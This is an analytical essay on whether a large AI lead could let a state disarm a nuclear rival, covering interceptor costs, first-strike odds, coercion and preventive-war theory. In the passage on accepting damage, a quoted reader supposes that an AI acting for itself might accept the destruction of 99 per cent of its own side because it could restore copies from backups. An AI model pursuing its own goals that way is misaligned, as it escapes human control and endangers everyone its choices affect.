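The interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. Pimpale uses 55 per cent. The campaign group Space4Peace's *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble* quotes 57 per cent from an organisation that supports missile defence, but objects that the tests were highly contrived. The Pentagon fielded most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. The American Physical Society concludes that no American system has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental missiles. According to Breaking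 Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022), the Missile Defense Agency rejected that conclusion when the first edition of the society's study appeared, citing recent successes and a favourable report from the Pentagon's testers.

Even taken at face value, a 55 per cent success rate is far too low to stop the weapons that survive. If one Russian submarine fired 64 warheads, the 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of them, and the other 40 would get through. Against 11 warheads without decoys, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. That would raise the chance of stopping any one warhead to 96 per cent, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one got through. Both percentages assume that failures are unrelated, but a design flaw or a convincing decoy could defeat all four interceptors.

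### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence system that would include interceptors in orbit and protect against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. He expected the system, now called Golden Dome, to be fully operational before he left office in January 2029. The current plan is more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first phase will mostly connect and upgrade equipment the Pentagon already has, to deter a limited attack by a smaller state or a strike on America's leaders. A second phase, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

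General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, and Trump has asked for $18 billion more. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It priced an illustrative design because the government has published few details of its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute gives a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in space.

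Those interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the cost of acquiring CBO's system, or just over $700 billion. That would buy 7,800 satellites able to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). CBO does not expect the whole system to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, but ten missiles is close to the number that one surviving Chinese submarine could fire.

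The United States may never build the orbital layer. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead unless the price is acceptable, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 doubt it is worth the money. In December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped several companies from its competition to develop the interceptors. One was SpaceX, which lost its part in the software for coordinating the interceptors, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. Lockheed Martin and Anduril are among those still competing.

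### A hundred thousand interceptors for $20 billion

Pimpale proposes a much larger orbital layer at a much lower price. He thinks a state with a large AI lead could build about 100,000 space-based interceptors in three to five years for around $20 billion. He assumes each missile in a salvo requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so defending against a salvo of ten would require 100,000.

That assumption is cautious. By the American Physical Society's figures, 100,000 interceptors could engage 27 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together if the defender took 30 seconds to decide, or about 60 if the interceptors fired automatically. Automatic firing would be dangerous in peacetime because the system might attack a civilian rocket. But a state that had just launched a first strike would know that retaliation was coming, and could switch to automatic firing for the next few hours. Covering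 Russian submarines in the Arctic would take more satellites, because the satellites' orbits would have to reach further north.

That many interceptors would therefore be enough for one missed submarine, but the price is much harder to believe. Pimpale assumes each one-tonne interceptor costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) use $1.3 million per interceptor before launch, which they call a best case that the Pentagon is unlikely to achieve. The table shows what 100,000 interceptors would cost under different assumptions about build and launch costs.

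| Launch price per kilogram | Total cost at $100,000 per interceptor | Total cost at $1.3 million per interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (Pimpale's forecast for reusable rockets) | $20 billion | $140 billion |
| $1,600 (Pimpale's figure for today) | $170 billion | $290 billion |
| $4,200 (what SpaceX charges customers, according to Stein and colleagues) | $430 billion | $550 billion |

The American Physical Society estimates that SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites cost about $3 million a tonne, including launch. At that price, Pimpale's 100,000 tonnes would cost $300 billion, though the society adds that no Pentagon programme has yet achieved savings like Starlink's across a whole system. If satellites last five years, keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades takes about 31,000, so CBO's estimate implies a far higher price of roughly $23 million per satellite. On that basis, 100,000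 satellites would cost $2.3 trillion.

Even if the scheme cost ten times Pimpale's estimate, or $200 billion, a superpower could afford it. Spread over five years, that would take about 5 per cent of an American defence budget of more than $800 billion a year. A superpower could not afford the scheme if it cost 100 times his estimate, as CBO's figures suggest it would.

Launching 100,000 tonnes of satellites would take 1,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket at its intended capacity of 100 tonnes, or about five flights a week for four years. Stein and colleagues expect about a fifth of such satellites to fail or fall out of orbit each year, so the owner would also have to build and launch 20,000 replacements a year. A state that took five years to build the constellation would have to keep working at the same pace to maintain it.

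### What AI could and could not improve

AI could improve the interceptor's kill vehicle most, because much of the vehicle's performance depends on software. AI might also recognise a launch sooner. Stein and colleagues consider a system that fires 15 seconds after a missile takes off, instead of the 45 seconds now needed for a solid-fuel missile. Against a missile like the Hwasong-18, this would give the interceptor 150 seconds instead of 120 and reduce the number of satellites needed by at least a third.

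AI can't make a satellite hover over a launch site. Faster interceptors could reach missiles from farther away, so fewer satellites would be needed, but they require much heavier boosters. In the calculations by Stein and colleagues, a system with interceptors that reach 8 kilometres a second needs the fewest satellites but costs the most.

Telling decoys from warheads is partly a software problem. Pimpale proposes hundreds of cheap ground-based missiles, each carrying tens of kill vehicles. Suppose there are 300 missiles with 20 kill vehicles each, a surviving Russian submarine fires 64 warheads, and the defence can't tell the warheads from their decoys. With ten decoys per warhead, the defence can aim eight kill vehicles at each object. If each kill vehicle has today's 55 per cent success rate and failures are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that no warhead gets through. With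 100 decoys per warhead, there is less than one kill vehicle per object, and about 31 warheads get through.

If AI could rule out nine decoys in ten, the defence would be back to the easier case. But AI can do this only if the sensors record some difference between a decoy and a warhead, and there may be none when both are inside identical balloons. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy off course but barely move a heavy warhead. This needs far less power than destroying a missile. The American Physical Society does not expect lasers to be able to destroy missiles in the boost phase within 15 years. The other side could respond with heavier decoys, but then each missile would carry fewer warheads.

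### Ways round a shield

The threatened state could see the defence being built and prepare for it. It could build missiles that burn out sooner. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build one that finished burning in 100 seconds. That would leave an interceptor about 50 seconds instead of 120, and the defence would need more than five times as many satellites. The state could also add decoy rockets, or group its mobile launchers so that they could fire together. Stein and colleagues describe a timed attack in which silo missiles use up the nearest interceptors and mobile launchers then fire through the gap. A force that has just lost its commanders and most of its weapons would find such an attack hard to coordinate.

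The satellites are vulnerable to attack. A 1990 study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors for about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. Russia and China have both tested missiles that can hit satellites, though these are probably much more expensive than the weapons in the study. Both also appear to have lasers that can dazzle or damage sensors, and American officials believe Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Pimpale argues that after a first strike the threatened state would have few launch sites left for attacking the satellites. But it could attack them in an earlier crisis, or while the first interceptors were being launched.

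Even one surviving warhead could blind a mid-course defence. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would leave a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, which would block some of the radars that track warheads. A surviving submarine could therefore detonate its first warhead in space to protect the rest. This is a serious problem for the claim that a shield only has to deal with the few weapons that survive. Interceptors that strike during boost would avoid it if they destroyed the missile before it released that first warhead.

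Other weapons stay out of space. Cruise missiles fly too low for interceptors built for space to reach them. Pimpale considers them a minor threat, because ordinary air defences can shoot them down and most need an aircraft or submarine to carry them close to the target. Russia is developing one, Burevestnik, whose nuclear engine would in theory give it unlimited range. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, but they launch on ordinary rockets and are vulnerable while the rockets are firing. They are also so heavy that Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 ordinary warheads.

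Russia has also built Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a warhead to an enemy's coast. Outsiders have verified little of what Russia says about it. Pimpale thinks sonar near the main coastal cities could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could destroy it. He also expects the network that found the submarines to find Poseidon, but an attacker that needs missile defence because it could not find all the submarines cannot count on that. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers nuclear weapons smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. No interceptor could stop those, but they would deter an attack only if the attacker knew or suspected they were there, and it would then start looking for them.

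## How sure would an attacker have to be, and what could it gain by threats?

The fourth premise is that the leading state could exploit its advantage, either by striking or by making a threat that its rival believes. A strike makes sense only if the rival could retaliate with very little, and the chance of that depends on several probabilities multiplied together.

### What the odds add up to

Suppose the rival has 300 warheads. A first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, the rival launches half of the survivors, and missile defence stops 80 per cent of those. On average, 15 warheads survive, 7.5 are launched and 1.5 land. If each warhead's fate is independent of the rest, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of landing, and the chance that none lands is 0.995^300, or about 22 per cent. Even after doing well at every stage, the attacker would have about a 78 per cent chance of suffering at least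 one nuclear explosion.

To raise its chance of escaping unharmed to 95 per cent with the same defences, the attacker would have to destroy 99.8 per cent of the warheads, leaving an average of half a warhead.

The attacker's failures are unlikely to be independent, though. If it misses a submarine, all the weapons aboard survive, and one flaw in its tracking software could spare every submarine at once. In the table, all the averages stay the same and only the pattern of failures changes.

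| Pattern of failures | Average number landing | Chance that none lands | Average number landing if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each warhead survives or fails separately | 1.5 | 22 per cent | 1.9 |
| Warheads survive and launch in groups of 12, as on a Chinese submarine | 1.5 | 55 per cent | 3.4 |
| The strike destroys all 300 or none | 1.5 | 95 per cent | 30 |

Correlation makes a clean strike more likely but a failed one much worse. In the last row, the attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of about 30 nuclear explosions on its own territory. A leader who considered only the probability of success would prefer that row, even though its worst case is the most severe of any row.

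The inputs matter at least as much as the pattern. If the strike destroyed 90 per cent of the warheads and the defence stopped 60 per cent of the rest, six would land on average, and the chance that none did would be about 0.2 per cent. With figures of 99 and 90 per cent, that chance would be 86 per cent. The first case is near-certain disaster and the second is probable success, and the attacker would have to guess which figures were right. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, an engineer needs about 300 successes in a row, but nobody can rehearse a first strike even once.

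Partly for this reason, the political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that AI will not make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state reliable. He adds that the task is extremely complex and that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. An attacker could still test parts of its plan, for example by practising against its own submarines and firing interceptors at its own missiles. But those trials would cover only the easier half of the problem, which is how well the equipment works against forces the attacker already understands.

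### How large the prize would have to be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a threshold for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, V the value of the prize, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of acting at all. The expected gain is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan treats waiting as worth about zero, so a strike pays when

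V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If a strike harms the attacker only when it fails, then at even odds the gain from success has to be worth as much as the damage from failure to justify striking. At a 95 per cent chance of success it has to be worth about 5 per cent of that damage, and at 99 per cent about 1 per cent. If a failed strike would kill ten million of the attacker's people, a leader who accepted this reasoning would strike at 95 per cent for anything worth more than about 530,000 lives, and at 99 per cent for anything worth more than about 100,000.

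These thresholds are uncomfortably low. Some governments might well think that permanent freedom from nuclear threats, or control of world politics, is worth that much. But the formula assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, which few people are about their own country's destruction. A risk-neutral leader would regard a 1 per cent chance of losing everything as no worse than the certain loss of a hundredth of it.

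The prize an attacker needs also depends on the value of waiting. Suppose that continued peace is worth a tenth of D. The attacker gives that up by striking, so at a 99 per cent chance of success the prize has to be worth 11 per cent of D instead of 1 per cent. A government that expected to be attacked would put a negative value on waiting and accept a smaller prize.

Tan mainly studies the race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses the nuclear standoff as a contrast. In Tan's model, making an AI catastrophe more severe does not persuade either competitor to hold back, because the catastrophe would hit both whichever of them caused it. Nuclear retaliation falls on the state that struck first, so making it more severe raises the threshold for attacking, as long as the attacker doubts that it can prevent retaliation.

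### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case against the gamble

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that this doubt would persist. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani said that to be certain it had located every weapon, a state would also have to be certain it had seen through every countermeasure. The defender only needs to create uncertainty, which it can often do cheaply, for instance by making its launchers drive faster. Winter-Levy stressed that acting on the belief that every weapon had been located would mean firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons at another country.

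He also argued that the difference between the two dangers facing the leader favours caution. Governments have a fairly clear idea of what nuclear war would look like, but much less idea of what would happen if a rival won the race to advanced AI, or whether that would be so bad.

Both of them accept that a sudden jump in AI would weaken this case. According to Winter-Levy, what matters is whether AI produces military advantages faster than the threatened state can adapt. If AI suddenly got better at analyzing intelligence the leader already collects, the rival would see no new satellites or factories and might not respond at all. But the leader would still need to test the new methods and revise its war plans, and governments rarely do that as quickly as technical breakthroughs happen. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's argument that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable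 even for extremely advanced AI, but he was not sure he would go that far.

### What the American monopoly shows

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could have used them against the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it did not. Winter-Levy attributes this to ethical and political restraint. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, did not want another war, and did not want the world to see them as aggressors.

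This is real evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. The United States had few bombs for most of those years and would have had to deliver them with slow aircraft. The Soviet army could have answered by advancing into western Europe. American leaders therefore faced non-nuclear retaliation and could not have been confident of a quick victory. A state with the capabilities Pimpale describes would have a much more tempting option.

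Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when Soviet forces still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Its author thinks Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike. In reality these weapons arrived gradually, and each side had time to protect its forces.

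The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, or in the 1950s, when it still had a large lead in nuclear weapons. The temptation to attack is speculative, so this record of restraint should count for something in any estimate of what a future president would do. It is weaker evidence about other governments, because only one country, under one president, has held a nuclear monopoly.

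### Would a leader accept some damage?

The combined-odds calculation treats a single landed warhead as failure, but many strategists do not. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines success as avoiding "unacceptable damage", which leaves open how much damage a government would accept.

Winter-Levy described a long dispute over whether it is worth being able to destroy most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic specialists think a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation think the ability is worth having, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think it makes American threats to escalate more believable. Damage limitation has long been American policy.

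A strike that left an average of 1.5 warheads to land afterward would therefore be a disaster on the first view and arguably a success on the second. In Tan's terms, a leader who cares less about the cities has a smaller D, so the required prize is proportionally smaller.

In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader suggested that an AI acting for itself might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side, because it could restore lost copies from backups and rebuild. A respondent agreed that the size of the advantage an attacker needs depends on what it values. A democracy would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, while a dictatorship might have fewer qualms. The respondent added that once machines do most of the work, a government has less practical need to protect its citizens, and expected this to encourage brinkmanship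 more than deliberate nuclear war. That seems right, since leaders who are safe in bunkers would still lose most of what they rule if their threats led to war.

### The nuclear taboo and smaller warheads

A leader might also refrain from attacking because of the nuclear taboo, the moral and political aversion to using nuclear weapons that some scholars credit for their non-use since 1945. Pimpale suggests that the taboo depends heavily on the expected number of deaths. Cold War planners expected fallout to kill tens of millions in the target country. He expects accurate, low-yield weapons to kill tens of thousands, which he regards as within the range of wars that states already choose to start.

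Using smaller warheads to reduce casualties would make an attack less certain to succeed. By the cube-root rule for silos, a warhead with a hundredth of the explosive power has to land about 4.6 times closer to do the same damage. That may be feasible against a fixed silo, but small warheads are poorly suited to attacking mobile launchers. In most public models of such attacks, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and smaller warheads cover less ground. To limit casualties and still be sure of success, an attacker would need even better tracking.

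The taboo may not depend only on the number of people killed. If Winter-Levy is right about the 1940s, American leaders also worried about starting a war and being seen as the aggressor, and a low-yield attack would not remove either concern. However few people the first strike killed, the retaliation would use ordinary high-yield weapons, aimed at whatever the victim chose.

### Could AI advice make a leader too confident?

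Lalwani's president doubts the AI, but another president might trust it. Suppose an AI system estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its analysis is wrong and the true figure is 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then about 94 per cent, so a strike would be justified only if the prize were worth at least about 6 per cent of D. A leader who accepted the 99 per cent estimate would strike for a prize worth only about 1 per cent of D.

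*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives reasons to expect this mistake. New technologies often go through a period of hype, when people think they work better than they do. Users then stop looking for errors, a tendency called automation bias. The article's main example is missile warning, where developers would have to train an AI on simulated attacks because there have been so few real ones. The problem would be worse for an AI advising on a disarming strike, because nobody has ever carried one out against a nuclear-armed state.

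*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate it. Manipulation is a serious problem here, because the state under threat has a strong reason to feed false data to the system that counts its submarines. Governments have wanted machine advice on such questions before. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike (*Out of the Loop Again*, 2025).

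There are reasons to expect more caution. The *Texas National Security Review* article notes that armed forces want systems that work, that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and that the American military is already adopting AI more slowly because it is hard to validate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision, so AI does not have the role that many studies and films give it. AI could even reduce an attacker's confidence. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* points out that nuclear theory rests on a handful of crises and a limited number of war games. It proposes testing ideas such as damage limitation by running large numbers of simulations, which could expose weak assumptions.

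I find it hard to say which tendency would win, and it would probably vary by government.

### What a threat could gain

A state with nuclear primacy might never need to strike. Pimpale thinks it would have enormous leverage anyway, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which one state's AI has disabled every other arsenal. That state could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

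Short of that extreme, the threatened government has to weigh giving in against the risk of refusing. Let q be the chance, in its view, that refusing will lead to a successful disarming strike, L what it would lose in that strike, and C what it would lose by giving in. Giving in looks better when C < q × L. If q is 5 per cent, the government might surrender a disputed reef, but not its own rule or its core territory, which are worth nearly as much as everything it would lose in the strike. This fits Winter-Levy's view that nuclear-armed states are hardest to coerce over territorial integrity and the survival of the regime. Even small concessions are worse than they seem, because each one invites another demand.

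Making the threat also weakens it. A first strike is most likely to succeed as a surprise, but a government that receives an ultimatum will send out its submarines and mobile launchers. To carry out its threat, the leader would then have to attack a dispersed and alert force, with a much lower chance of success than before the ultimatum.

Secrecy causes a similar problem. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could be in a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its forces. It would then see no reason to back down. If the attacker revealed the attack, the victim would repair the damage. Visible capabilities, such as a large missile defence, are more useful for threats but give the rival more time to respond.

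The American nuclear monopoly is also a discouraging precedent for would-be coercers. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy pointed out that American conventional superiority did not bring victory over North Vietnam or the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

A leader might automate a threat to make it more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. But the threatened state could automate its retaliation for the same reason.

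### Dominance that leaves deterrents intact

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that AI might bring. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Their examples include advanced drones, devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure.

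Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons deter attacks on a state's vital interests but do little to protect its lesser ones. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with much better AI could therefore win proxy wars and dominate regions that its rivals would not fight a nuclear war over. If China were that state, they argue, the United States would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

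By the standard in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive military advantage requires undermining a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, so this would not qualify. The distinction matters less if the leading state can keep taking small steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that builds up overwhelming conventional forces, uses propaganda to persuade a rival's elite that resistance is hopeless, and makes one limited demand after another. It might also carry out deniable attacks that slow the rival's industry and research.

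According to the same essay, the main weakness of this strategy is that nobody can reliably predict when a demand will provoke a nuclear response. This may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour. A persuasive AI might talk a leader into giving way, though the essay says the leader's own AI advisers would probably blunt such manipulation. Some of the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues class as subnuclear may also provoke a nuclear response. For example, a cyberweapon that disabled all of Russia's infrastructure at once could easily meet the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine.

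Economic growth is a safer route, but its value is uncertain. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot force it to give up much that it cares about. American output is now about 15 times Russia's. Binder thinks a fully automated economy's output might double every year. If America's did and Russia's stood still, the ratio would reach a thousand in about six years. Russia would then be roughly as outmatched as North Korea is now, and perhaps about as hard to coerce.

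### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

The odds in the 300-warhead example are very different for arsenals of other sizes, as the table shows using the same assumptions. The strike destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, half of the survivors launch, and the defence stops 80 per cent of those launched, with each warhead's fate independent of the others.

| State | Warheads counted | Average number landing | Chance that none lands |
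|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 (deployed) | 9.0 | about 0.01 per cent |
| China | 620 (stockpile) | 3.1 | 4 per cent |
| Pakistan | 170 (stockpile) | 0.9 | 43 per cent |
| North Korea | 60 (stockpile) | 0.3 | 74 per cent |

The table overstates weaker states' ability to retaliate in some ways and understates it in others. A surprise attack might catch most of China's warheads in storage and leave it with far fewer to fire. Not every warhead could reach a distant attacker. But North Korea would not need to reach the United States to do serious damage, since it could retaliate against South Korea or Japan.

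Russia would be the hardest of the four to disarm, and its submarines under the Arctic ice make it harder still. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* still ranks China as the more difficult opponent for the United States, because China could use its own AI to protect its leaders from manipulation, automate its factories and strengthen its nuclear forces. Each improvement would give China more time to make the next. According to the essay, Russia is almost unable to compete in AI unless another country, such as China, supplies it with chips and models. The essay predicts that Russia's economic influence will fade until its nuclear weapons are nearly all it has left, and compares this to the decline of the Soviet Union.

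The right ranking depends on how quickly an AI lead becomes a military one. After a sudden breakthrough, existing forces would matter most, and China would be more exposed than Russia. If the change took a decade, industrial and technical capacity would matter more, and China could close many of its gaps. The Soviet comparison has limits in either case. The Soviet Union's arsenal did not prevent its political collapse, but no foreign government disarmed it or dictated its policies while it lasted, and Russia inherited the weapons.

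The smaller nuclear states are easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of launcher, and most are easier to pressure because they depend more on trade with larger powers. North Korea, for example, depends on China for imports such as food and oil, which gives China influence over it. A great power with a large AI lead might be able to disarm one of these states, or make it dependent, without gaining much advantage over its main rival.

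World dominance would require defeating more than one opponent. Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage involves disabling all other states' arsenals at the same time. If an American strike had a 95 per cent chance of success against China and, very generously, a 90 per cent chance against Russia, the chance of both succeeding would be about 86 per cent, assuming the outcomes were independent. Russia would also see the attack on China, which would use up many of the warheads that the United States has deployed.

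## How fear of falling behind could cause a crisis or a war

A government that fears losing its second-strike capability may act long before it loses it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the actual pace of AI progress matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. Predd, Chessen and Smith ran exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

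Leaders can already find published claims that might alarm them. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that AI, combined with other technologies, provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. The evidence suggests that submarines are much harder to track and destroy than this implies, but a worried government might act before weighing that evidence.

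### Why the rising state's promises may not help

War is destructive, so rivals can usually find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how rivals can fail to reach a settlement even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep that promise. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

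In a simplified version of his model, two states divide some benefit, such as territory or influence, every year. The declining state prefers to fight now if

W₀ > b + δW₁.

W₀ is what the state falling behind expects to gain from a war this year. Before the balance shifts, its rival can hand over at most b, the whole of this year's benefit. W₁ is what the state would expect to gain from a war next year, which is also the least its rival could then offer to keep the peace. The discount factor δ makes next year's gains worth slightly less than this year's.

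Suppose that all present and future benefits are worth 100, this year's share of them is worth 5, the discount factor δ is 0.95, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning now expects 48 from fighting. If its chance will fall to 58 per cent next year, waiting is worth up to 49, so its rival can offer enough to prevent war. If its chance will fall to 30 per cent, waiting is worth at most 28, and no offer this year is enough. In this example, the rival cannot offer enough if the state's chance of winning will fall by more than about 3.4 percentage points in a year.

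The same state could lose those 30 points peacefully over 15 years, at two points a year. The speed of the decline makes a deal impossible, which is why recursive self-improvement is more worrying than ordinary growth. A rival that makes 30 months of progress in six months could shift the balance too fast for any concession to compensate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They think preventive war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. In principle, the leader could solve this problem by giving the laggard something the leader could not take back, such as joint control of the technology. One reason this might fail is that leaders may be very reluctant to trade away national sovereignty, even where global coordination requires it, according to *AI takeoff and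 nuclear war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's work on the causes of war to a sudden jump in AI.

### The leader's own nuclear weapons

The example above describes a war without nuclear weapons. If a war would destroy 95 per cent of what is at stake, the state with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects only 3 from fighting. This year's benefit alone is worth 5, so the state could do better by waiting even if it expected nothing afterwards. An all-out war would be worse for it than waiting, however fast the balance was shifting. The United States, China and Russia are all in this position, because any of them that fell behind in AI would face a leader with a nuclear arsenal.

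A limited attack, such as a conventional strike on data centres, might not lead to nuclear war. Suppose the lagging state values its present position at 50 and a nuclear war at 0, and an attack has an even chance of stopping its rival's project. The worse the state thinks falling behind would be, the more risk of escalation it should accept.

| Value of falling behind | Expected value of an attack that does not escalate | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
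|---|---|---|
| 10 (the rival can dictate terms) | 30 | 67 per cent |
| 25 | 37.5 | 33 per cent |
| 40 (the deterrent still works) | 45 | 11 per cent |

The first row is an extreme case in which a government considers life under a dominant rival not much better than nuclear war. Few governments would say this, although some might think losing power would be nearly as bad. A government that expects its deterrent to survive has far less reason to gamble. Mueller also points out that some forms of sabotage are so cheap that they could tempt an attacker even if the chance of success were tiny.

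### Preventive wars that American leaders considered

After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American leaders knew that their nuclear advantage would shrink, and some wanted to use it before it did. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

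Truman's advisers had already examined the idea in NSC-68, the strategy paper they wrote that spring. They estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In a 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower asked whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954, his official policy rejected preventive war.

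China's nuclear programme was a much easier target, because it had not yet produced a weapon and the United States had thousands. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. But a State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October.

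American intelligence on the Chinese nuclear program was also poor. Analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A strike on the suspected plutonium site would have left the more important uranium plant running. A government trying to stop a secret AI project could easily make a similar mistake.

On both occasions, officials in Washington considered attacking out of fear of decline but decided against it. They doubted that they could defeat the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses, and they decided that they could live with a nuclear-armed China. A president who believed that a rival's AI would end American deterrence could not take the same view of the result. Governments have attacked when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed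 Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

### RAND's work on who would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) provide the fullest study of the question for AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

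Their framework, quoted in Import AI, has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the available forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be quick and the first state to develop AGI will keep its advantage.

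The leader may be more likely to attack than the laggard. A state with a temporary monopoly is a declining state in Powell's sense, because its rival would soon catch up if AI progress reached a ceiling. The leader would also know that the technology worked, and it might already have better weapons, whereas a laggard would have to act on a forecast. The laggard's nuclear weapons would still deter an attack for as long as they could survive one.

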